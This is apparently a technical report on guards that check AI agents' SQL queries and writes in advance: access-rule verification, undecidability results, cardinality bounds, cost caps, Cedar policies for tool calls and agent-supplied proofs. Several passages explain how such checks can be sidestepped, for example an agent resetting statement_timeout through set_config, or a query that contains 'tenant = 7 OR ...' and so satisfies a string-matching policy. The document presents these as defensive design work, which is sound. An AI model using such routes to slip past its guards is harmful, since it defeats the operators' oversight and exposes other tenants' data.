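The statement names one table and filters it correctly, but if tenant 8 has an order for customer 10, the cascade deletes that order too. A check can detect this by adding the cascade to the write before testing independence. If the designers require an order and its customer to share a tenant, the write passes.

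First-order queries can describe the effect of cascades that run from one table to the next without a cycle. But a cascading foreign key from a table to itself makes deletes recursive, so a first-order precondition may not exist. For example, if `customers.referred_by` cascades, deleting customer 10 also deletes everyone customer 10 referred, directly or through others.

Triggers can contain loops and set off other triggers, so it is undecidable whether an arbitrary set of them finishes. A guard can instead assume that a trigger may change any row of any table its code can write to, but it will then reject some harmless writes.

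The text of a write rarely determines how many rows it affects. `DELETE FROM orders WHERE amount < 60` deletes one row on the small instance and might delete a million on the live database. With the condition `id = 1`, it deletes at most one order directly, because `id` is a key, but cascades may delete any number of rows from other tables. Without such a condition on a key, the number usually depends on the data, so limiting it requires a runtime control.

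### Several writes in a row

For a fixed sequence of writes, a check computes the precondition backwards. Suppose the agent adds 20 to each of customer 10's cards and then subtracts 50. The subtraction needs balances of at least 50, so before the addition they must be at least 30. For a write $u_1$ followed by $u_2$,

$$\text{wp}(u_1; u_2,\, C) = \text{wp}(u_1,\, \text{wp}(u_2, C)).$$

An agent that chooses each write as it goes has no fixed sequence to check in advance. But if each write preserves an invariant on every database instance, any sequence of such writes preserves it too. Invariants are therefore useful for agents, because the guard can check one statement at a time without predicting the next.

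The harder cases are those in which one permitted step changes what later steps may do. In an earlier example, tenant 7 may see the details of every customer who has ordered from it. Suppose the agent may also add orders for tenant 7:

```
INSERT INTO orders VALUES (3, 7, 20, 1)
```

The new row belongs to tenant 7, and customer 20 exists, so the write satisfies the declared constraints and doesn't change any of tenant 8's rows. But customer 20, who belongs to tenant 8, now has an order from tenant 7, so the policy lets the agent read the customer's address, bo@mail. A guard could reject any write by the agent that could change the policy's view, but it would then also block a genuine customer's first order.

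### Can a right leak?

Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman studied such sequences in *Protection in operating systems* (1976). Their model is a table of permissions, the access matrix, with a row for each user or program and a column for each object. Each cell contains a set of rights, such as "own" or "read". A command tests whether certain cells contain certain rights and, if they do, adds or deletes rights, or creates or destroys users and objects. A right leaks if some sequence of commands adds it to a cell that did not contain it.

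Tripunitara and Li's *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited* gives an example in which Alice owns a file and nobody has the right to read anything. The only command that grants "read" requires the person granting it to already have "read", so nobody can ever obtain it and it can't leak. "Own" leaks as soon as Alice creates another file, but that leak is harmless, so an analyst has to decide which leaks matter.

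Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman proved that no algorithm can decide, for every set of commands and every starting matrix, whether a given right can leak. Their proof uses the matrix to simulate a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. Each tape cell becomes a user, and each user owns the next, which records the order of the cells. A user's rights to itself represent the symbol in its cell and, if the machine is currently reading that cell, the machine's state. Each step of the machine becomes a command that tests for the current state and symbol, deletes them and enters the new ones. When the machine needs more tape, a command creates another user. The right that represents the final state leaks if and only if the machine reaches that state, and no algorithm can decide for every machine whether it does.

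The result depends on what the commands can do. Harrison and Ruzzo later studied systems in which commands never delete or destroy anything:

| Restriction on commands | Is it decidable whether a right can leak? |
|---|---|
| None | No |
| One operation per command | Yes, NP-complete |
| No new users or objects | Yes, PSPACE-complete |
| No deletion, and at most one condition per command | Yes |
| No deletion, and at most two conditions per command | No |

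The original proof for commands with one operation contained a mistake, which Tripunitara and Li corrected. The proof left out all deletions because commands test only for the presence of rights. But under the 1976 definition, a right also leaks if one command deletes it and another enters it again. The problem is still in NP. Tripunitara and Li prefer a definition that compares each cell with the starting matrix, since regaining an old right is usually harmless. Whether a right can leak is undecidable in general under that definition too.

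If nobody can create users or objects, there are finitely many possible matrices. With three users, four objects and two rights, there are 24 possible entries and about 17 million matrices, which a computer can search. A guard can also refuse all `GRANT` statements by type, but this doesn't help when ordinary tables determine permissions, as in the example with customer 20.

### Processes with a fixed set of actions

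Other researchers have studied whole applications, in which queries, inputs and updates alternate. Around 2000, Serge Abiteboul and colleagues introduced relational transducers, which take tables of input, store state and produce tables of output, for online commerce. In early versions, the stored state only accumulated inputs. *Querying Schemas With Access Restrictions* (2012) reports that undecidability already arises if such a transducer may store only some of the input's columns instead of complete rows.

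*Specification and verification of data-driven Web applications* (Deutsch, Sui and Vianu, 2007) describes websites in a similar form. The product database stays fixed during a run, while separate state tables record changing information such as the contents of the shopping cart. At each step, the user chooses at most one row for each kind of input, and first-order rules determine the new state, the actions and the next page. A typical property to verify is that the shop never ships a product before the user has paid the right price. Verification is undecidable in general because a rule can trigger an action whenever any chosen first-order sentence is true. Proving that the action never happens would then require proving that the sentence is never true.

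The problem becomes decidable if the specification is input-bounded. This means that "there is" and "for every" may range only over values in the current or previous input, and these values may not appear in conditions on state tables. For example, a rule for shipping a product may require that there is an amount that the user has just paid and that equals the price. It may not require that every product in the cart is in stock, because "every" would range over a state table. These limits apply to the property and to the rules for states and actions, while the rules for what users can choose have a separate restriction.

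With this restriction, a verifier only has to track how the few values in the current step relate to one another and to the constants in the specification, rather than the whole database. If the number of columns per table has a fixed limit, verification is PSPACE-complete, but even slight relaxations of the restriction make verification undecidable. *Automatic Verification of Database-Centric Systems* (Deutsch, Hull and Vianu, 2014) reports that a verifier called WAVE took only seconds on specifications modelled on sites such as Dell and Expedia.

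That survey also covers business processes that update a single record, such as an order's status, product and coupon, while the database stays fixed. Verification is decidable if the database has no constraints and the process does no arithmetic. A single key constraint makes it undecidable. So does letting the process add and subtract 1, because the record can then simulate a machine with counters. Verification becomes decidable again if no field's value depends on that field's earlier values. This condition allows a customer to change the delivery method any number of times, but it rules out repeated charges to a gift card, because each new balance depends on the last.

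*Verification of Relational Data-Centric Dynamic Systems with External Services* (Bagheri Hariri, Calvanese and colleagues, 2012) studies processes that can change the whole database and get new values from outside services. This is closer to an agent that writes data and takes in text from users. Even though verification starts from a known instance, it is undecidable in general. It becomes decidable if the number of different values in the database at any one time has a fixed limit and the property being checked follows a value only while it remains stored. The total number of values that pass through the database over time can be unlimited. A scratch table that the agent regularly clears could stay within such a limit, but a growing table of orders doesn't. Whether a process stays within some limit is also undecidable, but a tool can check a sufficient condition from the process's rules.

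Another approach lets the database grow but checks only runs in which each action modifies recently added values. *Recency-Bounded Verification of Dynamic Database-Driven Systems (Extended Version)* (2016) shows that checking these runs is decidable for any fixed limit on how many recent values an action may modify. A higher limit covers more runs, but as with a search for small counterexamples, finding no violation does not rule out violations in runs beyond the limit.

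### When the agent sees each result

These methods apply to an agent if it has a fixed set of actions, such as "add an order" or "charge a card", and chooses only the action and its values. The "user" in Deutsch, Sui and Vianu's model can be a program, and the verifier checks every choice the user could make at every step. It therefore doesn't matter that the agent sees each result before choosing the next action, or that text planted in the data may influence the choice. However, the verifier also reports violations that require choices no sensible agent would make.

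An agent that writes its own SQL has no such list of actions, so a guard has to rely mainly on invariants that it can check one statement at a time. Some rules about the order of events fit this form if the database records the events. For example, "never ship before payment" becomes "every parcel belongs to a paid order", as long as nobody can delete payment records or insert false ones.

An invariant about single instances can still miss errors that arise between steps. Suppose the agent reads a balance of 80 on card 1, subtracts 50 itself and runs

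```
UPDATE cards SET balance = 30 WHERE id = 1
```

This write keeps all balances non-negative on every instance, so the check accepts it. But if the customer has spent 60 since the balance was read as 80, the balance is now 20, and the write raises it to 30 instead of failing. Adding `AND balance = 80` makes the statement do nothing if the balance has changed. The guard can require the statement to include such a condition before execution, but only the database can test whether it holds when the write runs.

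## Bounding running time, rows and cost in advance

A query can satisfy every access rule and still overload the database. This one counts pairs of tenant 7's orders:

```
SELECT COUNT(*) FROM orders AS a, orders AS b
WHERE a.tenant = 7 AND b.tenant = 7 AND a.amount < b.amount
```

The query always finishes and returns a single number, but if tenant 7 has a million orders, a simple plan compares $10^{12}$ pairs. A check on resource use therefore has to consider separately whether a query terminates, how many rows it returns, and how much data the database must read and process.

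### Termination

A query without recursion or user-defined functions always terminates, because the database evaluates it with loops over finite tables. This guarantee is weak, because the query can still run for a very long time. With $k$ table references and $n$ rows per table, the database may have to try $n^k$ combinations of rows. PostgreSQL also has a built-in function that waits for a given number of seconds, so `SELECT pg_sleep(1000000)` takes about eleven and a half days.

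Recursive SQL is Turing-complete, but even a simple recursive query can run forever. Suppose customers 10 and 11, both of tenant 7, are recorded as each other's referrer. The earlier query for everyone customer 10 brought to the shop still stops, because `UNION` discards rows it has already found. With `UNION ALL`, the query would add 10, 11, 10, 11 and so on without end. If the agent adds a column that counts the steps with `depth + 1`, the query runs forever even with `UNION`, because every new row has a different depth.

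*Language-Integrated Recursive Queries* (Herlihy, Shaikhha and colleagues, 2025) lists six properties that a compiler can check, and proves that a recursive query with all six reaches its final result in finitely many steps. Two of these properties, discarding duplicates and not computing new values, rule out the loops above. The paper's tool checks queries written in the programming language Scala, but a guard could look for the same properties in the syntax tree of an agent's SQL.

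Such a guard would reject some harmless queries. For example, a query with a step counter and the condition `depth < 20` in its recursive part stops after about 20 rounds, so a special rule should allow it. Oracle requires `UNION ALL` in recursive queries, so the rule about duplicates would block all recursive queries there.

A recursive query can also stop too early. Herlihy and colleagues ran a query that refers to itself twice to find all connections along a chain of three links. PostgreSQL 15 and DuckDB 1.2 returned five of the six connections without an error message.

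### Estimates of the number of rows

Before a database runs a query, its optimizer estimates how many rows each step will produce and uses these cardinality estimates to choose a plan. A guard could read the estimates and reject queries above some limit, but the estimates are not guaranteed to be accurate.

Most optimizers assume that conditions are independent. Suppose `orders` has 10 million rows, of which one in 1,000 belongs to tenant 7 and one in 100,000 to customer 10. For `tenant = 7 AND customer = 10`, the optimizer multiplies the two fractions and estimates 0.1 rows. If orders always have the same tenant as their customer, and customer 10 belongs to tenant 7, the tenant condition removes nothing and the query returns 100 rows, a thousand times the estimate.

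In 2015, Viktor Leis and colleagues tested how much estimation errors matter, using 113 handwritten queries on real data about films, now known as the Join Order Benchmark. All the systems they tested routinely misjudged the size of larger joins by a factor of ten or more. In PostgreSQL 9.4, wrong estimates kept about 10% of the queries from finishing in a reasonable time. *Still Asking* (Leis, Gubichev and colleagues, 2025), a retrospective on that work, adds that optimizers tend to underestimate on this benchmark as the number of joins grows, but overestimate on a newer one called SQLStorm. A guard therefore can't correct the estimates by multiplying them by a fixed safety factor.

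More recent measurements include larger errors. Zhang, Mayer and colleagues (2025), in *LpBound*, ran 400 queries that search for patterns in a network of publications. Each query used the table of links 11 to 28 times. PostgreSQL and a commercial system estimated one row for every query, which was too low by seven to eight orders of magnitude. DuckDB's estimates were too high, some by twelve orders of magnitude or more. A guard with a limit of a million estimated rows would have accepted every query on PostgreSQL. However, these queries join tables in a circle, which ordinary business queries rarely do, and the database versions tested were not the newest.

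Machine-learning estimators can do better on data similar to their training data. But *Can Large Language Models be a Cardinality Estimator?* (2026) reports that most of them generalise badly when the data change or new kinds of queries arrive, so they are a poor fit for agents.

### A guaranteed bound from table sizes

A guard needs a number that the result can't exceed. Suppose the company has three tables with two columns each: `likes` (customer, product), `stocks` (product, store) and `visits` (store, customer). The agent looks for customers who like a product that a store they visit has in stock:

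```
SELECT * FROM likes
JOIN stocks USING (product)
JOIN visits USING (store, customer)
```

If each table has $N$ rows and no duplicates, there are $N^3$ combinations of three rows. Any two of the rows fix the customer, product and store, so the result has at most $N^2$ rows. The best possible bound is $N^{1.5}$. With a million rows per table, the three figures are $10^{18}$, $10^{12}$ and $10^9$.

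The proof uses entropy, the measure of uncertainty from the discussion of bag containment. Choose one of the $M$ result rows at random, all equally likely, and call its customer, product and store $c$, $p$ and $s$. Then $H(c,p,s) = \log_2 M$. Knowing the customer as well as the product can't make the store more uncertain, which gives the first of these inequalities. The second holds because the entropy of a combination is never more than the sum of its parts:

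$$H(c,p) + H(p,s) \ge H(c,p,s) + H(p)$$
$$H(p) + H(s,c) \ge H(c,p,s)$$

Adding them and cancelling $H(p)$ gives

$$H(c,p) + H(p,s) + H(s,c) \ge 2\log_2 M.$$

Each pair on the left is a row of one of the tables, so its entropy is at most $\log_2 N$. Therefore $3\log_2 N \ge 2\log_2 M$, which means $M \le N^{1.5}$. The result reaches this bound if there are 1,000 customers, 1,000 products and 1,000 stores and each table contains every possible pair. Each table then has a million rows, and the result has a billion rows.

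Atserias, Grohe and Marx (2017), in *Size bounds and query plans for relational joins*, treat joins of any shape, in work they first presented in 2008. Give each table $R$ a weight $w_R \ge 0$ so that, for every column, the weights of the tables containing it add up to at least 1. The result then has at most

$$\prod_R |R|^{w_R}$$

rows. In the example, each column occurs in two tables, so a weight of ½ for each table is enough. An algorithm can find the best weights quickly by linear programming. Atserias and colleagues also proved that no better bound is possible from the table sizes alone, apart from a factor that depends only on the query.

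The bound applies to the final result, and intermediate results can be much larger. If a million customers all like the same product and a million stores stock it, a plan that joins `likes` and `stocks` first produces $10^{12}$ rows. The final result has at most a million, one for each row of `visits`. A different join order avoids the problem here, but on some data every order produces an intermediate result much larger than the final one. Some algorithms avoid this by joining all three tables at once, though Leis and colleagues note that they can be slower on ordinary queries and that only some systems have adopted them. To limit the work on other systems, a check would have to bound every intermediate result of the plan the database will use.

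### Tighter bounds from column statistics

We can learn very little about an ordinary join from table sizes alone. Suppose `orders` and `calls`, a table of phone calls from customers, each have a million rows, and the agent joins them on the customer. Each table has columns that the other lacks, so both need a weight of 1 and the bound is $10^{12}$ rows.

Statistics on how often each customer occurs improve this a great deal. If customer $c$ has $d_c$ orders and $e_c$ calls, the join returns $\sum_c d_c e_c$ rows. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

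$$\sum_c d_c e_c \le \sqrt{\sum_c d_c^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_c e_c^2}.$$

Suppose that in each table one customer has 1,000 rows and 999,000 others have one row each. The sum of squares is then $1{,}000^2 + 999{,}000 = 1{,}999{,}000$ for both tables, so the bounds are as follows:

| Statistics used | Most rows the join can return |
|---|---|
| Number of rows | 1,000,000,000,000 |
| Number of rows and the most rows per customer | 1,000,000,000 |
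| Sums of squares | 1,999,000 |

The last bound is exact if the same customer has 1,000 rows in both tables and the other customers also match.

LpBound uses such sums for many powers, not only squares. It treats the entropies of all combinations of columns as unknowns, writes the statistics and the general laws of entropy as linear constraints, and finds the largest entropy the result could have. *Ambidextrous Degree Sequence Bounds for Pessimistic Cardinality Estimation* (2025) gives some of the resulting bounds for a triangle of tables. According to one, the cube of the number of result rows is at most the product of the three tables' sums of squares. If each table has a million rows, every customer likes ten products, every product is in ten stores and every store has ten visitors, then each sum is 10 million. The result therefore has at most 10 million rows, not a billion.

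LpBound stores separate statistics for common values and for ranges of values to handle conditions such as `amount < 60`, but it doesn't support subqueries. On benchmarks with ordinary joins, Zhang and colleagues found that LpBound's errors covered a smaller range than those of PostgreSQL, DuckDB and the commercial system. It was also the most accurate estimator on the 400 network queries. Its bounds became looser as the number of tables grew. Computing one bound took 0.36 to 0.49 milliseconds on average, and computing the bounds for a query and all its partial joins took 1.5 to 10.5 milliseconds, which is fast enough for a guard.

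Leis and colleagues point out that ordinary estimates are often closer to the truth than worst-case bounds. Ordinary estimates may therefore suit an optimizer better, but a guard has to use a number that is never too low. If the bound is below the limit, the guard can accept the query, and if it is above, the result is "unknown". The guarantee also depends on current statistics, so after a large import the guard has to update them before relying on the bound again.

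### Queries that read a fixed number of rows

Some queries need only a few rows however large the tables become. Fan, Geerts and Libkin (2014), in *On Scale Independence for Querying Big Data*, call a query $Q$ scale-independent for a number $M$ if every instance $D$ has a part $D_Q$ with

$$|D_Q| \le M \quad \text{and} \quad Q(D_Q) = Q(D).$$

They proved that no algorithm can decide this for queries with nested negation, and found that few sensible conjunctive queries have the property on every instance.

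The definition also doesn't cover how to find the right rows. If the agent asks whether any order has an amount of exactly 60, one such order proves the answer is yes, but without an index the database may have to read the whole table to find it. Later work therefore uses access constraints, which combine a limit with an index. For example, a customer can have at most 200 orders, an order can have at most 40 parcels, and the database has an index for looking up each. A query for the parcels of customer 10 then reads at most 200 orders and 200 × 40 parcels, or 8,200 rows, even if the tables hold billions.

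Fan, Geerts and colleagues (2015), in *Querying Big Data by Accessing Small Data*, call such queries boundedly evaluable. Their example query returns the ages of drivers in accidents in one district of the UK on one day. The data contain at most 610 accidents per day and 192 vehicles per accident, so the query needs at most 234,850 rows from tables with more than 30 million in total. With 84 access constraints, 77% of the conjunctive queries they tested on these data were boundedly evaluable. Those queries took 9 seconds on average, compared with more than 14 hours in MySQL.

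But these limits came from the data, and a day with 611 accidents would exceed one. A guard can only rely on a limit that the database enforces or that someone regularly checks.

Deciding whether a conjunctive query is boundedly evaluable is possible but very hard: the problem is EXPSPACE-complete, so an algorithm may need exponential memory. One reason is that the query may be equivalent to a simpler one, and the check has to detect this. For example, if the constraints allow each order only one tenant, a query for an order that belongs to both tenant 7 and tenant 8 can be answered without reading any data.

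Fan and colleagues avoid the difficulty with a stricter test that takes polynomial time. Roughly, it checks whether the access constraints lead from the query's constants to every value the query needs. It also requires an index that can confirm that values used together come from the same row. Every conjunctive query that passes is boundedly evaluable, and every boundedly evaluable one has an equivalent version that passes. An agent whose query fails may therefore be able to rewrite it into one that passes.

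Cao, Fan and Yuan (2020) report in *Bounded Evaluation* that, for SQL with aggregates and duplicates, it is undecidable whether a query is boundedly evaluable, even without arithmetic. They give a polynomial-time test for membership in a core class of queries, and every boundedly evaluable query is equivalent to one in that class. Their indexes also store how often each combination of values occurs. For example, a list of the countries a friend has visited shows whether they have been to the UK, but counting those visits also requires knowing how many times the UK occurs.

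### Caps on bytes, time and rows

Many useful queries, such as a yearly total over all orders, have no small bound on how much data they read. Database systems offer several caps for such queries, and each limits something different.

BigQuery, Google's cloud data warehouse, can charge by the number of bytes a query reads. A dry run checks the query and estimates that number without running it. The estimate may be wrong if the tables change before the query runs. According to Google Cloud's *Estimate and control costs*, a user can also set a maximum number of bytes billed. If the estimate exceeds this maximum, the query fails before execution, without a charge. For clustered tables, which store rows with similar values together, the estimate is an upper bound, so BigQuery may reject a query that would have stayed below the maximum.

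A cap on bytes doesn't limit computation. The query that counts pairs of orders reads only a few megabytes for a million orders, but it may have to compare $10^{12}$ pairs. Customers who pay for computing capacity instead of bytes can set a maximum capacity, which limits how much a query can cost per hour but may make it run longer.

A statement timeout limits running time directly. PostgreSQL's `statement_timeout` setting cancels a statement that exceeds the given time, and the database undoes any changes the statement made to its tables. The timeout works for every query, including endless recursion, but the time already spent is lost and the agent gets an error instead of an answer. An ordinary user can change the setting, even through a `SELECT` that calls `set_config`, so a guard has to block both that function and the `SET` command, or enforce the time limit from outside the session.

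A row cap, such as `LIMIT 10`, limits the size of the result but often doesn't reduce the work needed to produce it. To find the largest order with `ORDER BY amount DESC LIMIT 1`, a database without a suitable index has to read all orders. With `WHERE amount = 61 LIMIT 10`, it can stop early only if it finds ten matches. Google Cloud warns that in BigQuery, `LIMIT` doesn't reduce the bytes read from a table that isn't clustered, and the customer pays for the full amount. On clustered tables, `LIMIT` can reduce the bytes read because the scan stops once it has enough rows.

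Any row cap, like HeimdaLLM's row limit, can make an answer incomplete. *When Can We Answer Queries Using Result-Bounded Data Interfaces?* (2018) studies which questions can still be answered completely when an interface limits the number of rows it returns. If the known constraints are inclusion dependencies, such as foreign keys, a capped result is useful only for checking whether any matching row exists. With functional dependencies, it also gives the values that must be the same in every matching row. For instance, if all of a customer's orders have the same tenant, one order is enough to learn the tenant, but a capped list can't show how many orders the customer has.

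A cap on each query doesn't limit the total data an agent reads to answer a question. *A Cost-Aware Agentic Architecture for NL-to-SQL over Nested Enterprise Schemas* (2026) compares four systems that translate questions into SQL, with medians ranging from 4 to 20 database executions per question. With a cap of 10 gigabytes per query, 20 executions could still read 200 gigabytes for one question. According to Google Cloud's *Manage costs*, the company's data agent does a trial run before each query and blocks the query if the estimate exceeds a set number of bytes, while a separate quota limits each user's daily total. Five questions at 200 gigabytes each would nearly exhaust a daily quota of one tebibyte (about 1,100 gigabytes), and the user might have to wait until the next day to ask another.

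## Restricting the query language or requiring a proof

Any check on free-form SQL has to leave some queries undecided. An organisation can reduce the number by restricting the agent to a smaller language where the hard cases can't arise. It can also require the agent to send a proof with each query.

### Procedures with parameters

The strictest restriction goes back to fixed templates. Programmers write every statement in advance, and the agent only picks one and supplies values:

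```
PREPARE orders_below (integer, integer) AS
SELECT * FROM orders WHERE tenant = $1 AND amount < $2
```

The application takes the tenant number `$1` from the user's session, and the agent chooses `$2`. The database parses the statement before it receives any values, so it rejects `60 OR 1=1` as an invalid integer instead of treating it as part of the condition.

The organisation now has to check each procedure only once, for all possible values, and the check can take hours or involve a person. Undecidability matters much less, because a programmer can rewrite the few procedures that a prover can't handle.

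The check does have to cover values that nobody had in mind. This procedure charges a gift card:

```
PREPARE charge (integer, integer) AS
UPDATE cards SET balance = balance - $1
WHERE id = $2 AND balance >= $1
```

The query never makes a balance negative, so it preserves the rule on balances. But if the agent charges -50, the balance rises by 50, so the designers also have to restrict `$1` to positive numbers.

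The main drawback is that the agent can ask only the questions that someone anticipated. In the study by Liu and colleagues, most of the o3 model's queries inspected tables or tested part of a query, and a list of business procedures would support few such queries.

### Plans and a fixed compiler

An agent has more freedom if it can combine approved pieces. It fills in a typed plan, for example "total amount, by customer, for last year", and an ordinary program compiles the plan into SQL. *Bounded Semantic Planning and Deterministic Compilation for Reliable Enterprise Text-to-SQL* (Ai, 2026) tested such a system on an insurance database.

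The language model reads the question and chooses from subjects, measures, attributes and routes that fixed software has retrieved for it. A route is a path of joins with a label such as `Policy>PolicyAmount#4`. The model can read a route's description but can't edit the route, and it can't name a table, a column or a join condition. In this database, one table records both who holds a policy and who sold it, and a code marks which relationship a row describes. Each relationship has its own route, so the compiler always adds the code that matches the chosen route.

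The compiler also guards against double counting. A hand-written semantic model marks which joins can multiply rows, and the compiler sums a measure before such a join. In the shop, an order of 50 that went out in two parcels would then count once. If the compiler has no safe way to combine the pieces, it refuses the query.

The system guarantees only that the same plan, semantic model, table mapping and compiler version always produce the same SQL, not that the plan fits the question. A static checker then examines the SQL, and the system blocks any query marked "violation" but allows those marked "undecidable". Here "undecidable" means only that the checker can't analyse the query, which this report calls "unknown". Allowing such queries would be risky if the checker were enforcing an access policy, although an attacker has fewer options when the model can't write its own SQL.

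Ai compared the system with a model that wrote SQL directly from the table definitions. Both used GPT-5.6 Luna and answered 38 questions three times each:

| | Direct SQL | Plan and compiler |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered correctly in all three runs | 21 of 38 | 37 of 38 |
| Runs with a wrong answer | 29 of 114 | 0 of 114 |
| Runs judged correct only on the test data | 7 of 114 | 0 of 114 |
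| Refusals | 0 of 114 | 1 of 114 |

The benchmark has 44 questions, but Ai excluded six after seeing the systems' outputs. On all 44, the score is 38 to 22. Ai also developed the compiler using these questions. Only the planning system received the semantic model, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from restricting the model and how much from the extra information.

Ai tested the design for correctness, not access rules, but it suits both. If the compiler adds the tenant filter to every use of a table, every plan satisfies the row policy, and the organisation has to verify one compiler instead of each query.

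A semantic model can't be used to answer questions it doesn't cover. Ai cites a 2026 study by dbt, a company that sells a similar product, on 11 questions from the same benchmark. The product answered the questions within the modelled part of the business but not the others, so it scored 72.7% overall, against 64.5% for direct SQL. Ai expects most organisations to combine the two approaches, and the free-form queries would then still need a guard.

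### Cedar

Cedar, an open-source language from Amazon Web Services (AWS), restricts the policies instead of the queries. A Cedar policy permits or forbids an action by a principal, such as a user or program, on a resource. The system allows a request if at least one "permit" policy applies and no "forbid" policy does. Suppose the agent gets orders through a tool called `ListOrders`, which takes a tenant number as text. Slightly simplified, the policy is

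```
permit (principal, action == Action::"ListOrders", resource)
when { principal.hasTag("tenant") &&
       context.input.tenant == principal.getTag("tenant") };
```

The tag comes from the user's login, so the agent can't change it.

A policy can compare values, do simple arithmetic and test whether something belongs to a group. It can't contain loops or search the stored data for anything that meets a condition. Each policy therefore depends on the request and a limited number of stored objects, which makes a complete translation into SMT formulas possible. *Cedar* (2024) describes the steps:

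1. The request becomes a set of unknown values. Integers become 64-bit numbers, so the formula also models overflow, which a proof about ideal whole numbers misses.
2. The stored data become unknown functions. One gives the attributes of each user, for example, and another gives the groups the user belongs to.
3. Each expression in the policy becomes a formula over these unknowns, with a special value for errors.
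4. Extra conditions rule out impossible groups.

The last step is needed for policies such as "team A belongs to team B, and B belongs to A". Groups can't contain each other, so this is never true, but without this step the solver would produce a solution in which two teams do. A rule quantified over all teams would prevent this but make the problem undecidable, so the translation states the rule only for the objects that the policy's expressions refer to, which is enough.

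To compare two policies, the solver takes a formula and looks for a request and stored data on which one policy is true and the other isn't. *Cedar* proves that this formula has no solution exactly when the policies agree on all valid inputs. Rego, another policy language, is based on Datalog and can express more than Cedar, but equivalence of Datalog programs is undecidable.

The 2024 proof was on paper. Torlak (2026), in *SymCert*, formalized the translation in Lean and proved it correct for the whole language. She also had to convert the solver's solutions into usable counterexamples, because the solutions describe infinitely many objects and may contain impossible groups outside the part the policy uses. The definitions took 2,239 lines and 158 hours, and the proofs took 21,747 lines and 505 hours. With these in place, building and verifying five analyses took one working day. One of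 the analyses tests containment for policies, meaning whether one set of policies allows everything that another allows.

On eight example applications, the median query took less than 20 milliseconds to generate and less than 40 to solve. The proofs assume that the SMT solver is correct. AWS runs a version written in Rust, and its developers test it daily against the Lean version on random inputs.

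### Cedar for agents' tool calls

In March 2026, AWS released a service that applies Cedar policies to agents' tool calls (AWS, *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available*, 2026). A gateway between the agent and its tools blocks each call unless a policy permits it.

Administrators can describe a rule in English and have a language model write the policy. An automated analysis then checks the policy for likely mistakes. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* gives the example of a policy that permits a discount if the quantity is at least 100, if it is below 100, or if the customer has platinum status. The analysis flags that this policy allows every discount request. It also detects conflicts between rules, such as one that permits gold customers refunds below 100 and another that forbids them any refund below 500.

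These questions concern policies and requests, not SQL. According to AWS's *Schema constraints*, a tool's input parameters are available to a policy as simple types such as integer or string. If the tool accepts SQL, the whole query is one string. A policy could require that string to match the pattern `*tenant = 7*`, but a query containing `tenant = 7 OR amount > 60` also matches, and it can return other tenants' rows.

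Cedar is more useful when the tools are procedures. Its analysis can prove that every permitted call to `ListOrders` contains the user's own tenant number. A containment check can prove that the SQL behind `ListOrders` returns only orders for the tenant number it receives. Together, the two proofs establish that every permitted call follows the row policy.

A Cedar policy can depend only on the current request, so AWS has added Dogwood, a language whose rules can also depend on earlier calls in the session. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* gives examples such as requiring an approval before a transfer or keeping a running total below a budget. InfoQ (2026) reports that AWS created a separate language because Cedar's analysis tools don't support these conditions. The gateway can still enforce such a rule on each call, but administrators can no longer prove in advance what a set of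 policies allows.

### Queries without nulls and duplicates

A milder restriction would keep a general query language but drop nulls and duplicate rows. *Time to Move on* argues for this on the basis of Rel, a language from RelationalAI, where all three authors work.

If some orders have no customer, the designers can move the customer into a separate table with one row for each order that has one. That table's customer column has no nulls, so `NOT IN` and `NOT EXISTS` give the same results again. Without nulls, conditions also behave as in ordinary logic. In SQL, an order with a null amount satisfies neither `amount < 60` nor `amount >= 60`. The database can still store everything in one wide table internally, so the extra tables don't have to make queries slower.

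The paper also describes a smaller change that keeps nulls but replaces SQL's three truth values with two. This change would alter the meaning of only one query in TPC-H and TPC-DS, two standard benchmarks.

The language can also compute totals without duplicate rows if it adds up a column over complete rows. In the refund example, the agent would define the set of shipped orders with their amounts, so order 1 would count once and two different orders of 50 would both count. But if the agent includes the parcel in each row, the total is still 100.

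In a language without duplicate rows, containment is decidable again for unions and for queries with "not equal". More pairs of queries would also be equivalent. For example, a join with `parcels` that returns each order's `id` and amount differs from the `WHERE EXISTS` version only in how many copies of each row it returns. Removing duplicates would help little with the row policy, and nested negation and recursion that computes new values would still cause the same problems. An organisation that keeps SQL can get some of the benefit by declaring every column `NOT NULL` and requiring queries to return keys.

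### Proofs supplied by the agent

A guard can require a proof instead of restricting the language. Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, developed this idea, which they called proof-carrying code, for operating systems that run programs from untrusted sources. The operating system publishes a safety policy, and the supplier of a program attaches a formal proof that the program obeys it.

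Finding a proof may take a long search or a clever idea, but checking one is mechanical, because each step must follow from earlier ones by a fixed rule. It doesn't matter who wrote the proof, because the checker rejects any invalid proof, even one from an agent that an attacker has manipulated.

For a query with joins, the agent could attach the steps of the chase that show every returned order belongs to tenant 7, and the guard would only have to check them. This helps most with schemas on which the chase may run forever, because the guard can follow the listed steps instead of searching for them. For queries with nested negation or aggregates, the agent could write the proof in a language such as Lean.

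In any given proof system, some safe queries cannot be proved safe, but the agent can often rewrite such a query into one that can, for example by adding `tenant = 7 AND` in front of a complicated condition. Requiring a proof works for safety because the policy provides the statement to prove, but there is usually no such statement for correctness.

### GenDB-V

AI agents can already write long proofs about database code. *GenDB-V* (Lao and Trummer, 2026) uses agents based on Claude Opus 5.5 to write programs that execute SQL queries and to prove that the programs return the right results. The agents also write contracts, which state what each function requires and guarantees. The system does not assume that any of this is correct, so Verus, a verifier for the Rust programming language, translates the code, contracts and proofs into formulas for an SMT solver to check.

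Before an agent starts, a fixed program translates the SQL template and the schema into the statement that the agent has to prove. In simplified form, it is

$$E(D, p) \in R(D, p) \quad \text{for every permitted instance } D \text{ and all allowed values } p,$$

where $E$ is the agent's program and $R$ is the set of results that SQL permits. There may be several, for instance when the query doesn't specify an order. The agent can't edit this statement, and the system rejects proofs with skipped steps.

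Suppose the program counts orders with an amount above $k$. It goes through the amounts and adds one to a counter at each match. The agent proves that after $i$ rows, the counter equals the number of matches among the first $i$ rows. This is true at the start and every step preserves it, so at the end the counter equals the number of matches in the whole table. If a constraint rules out negative amounts, the agent can add a shortcut that returns the number of rows whenever $k$ is negative, as long as it also proves the shortcut correct.

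The agent may also design how the data are stored. It could then keep only the totals that a query needs, so it must prove that its storage preserves every row.

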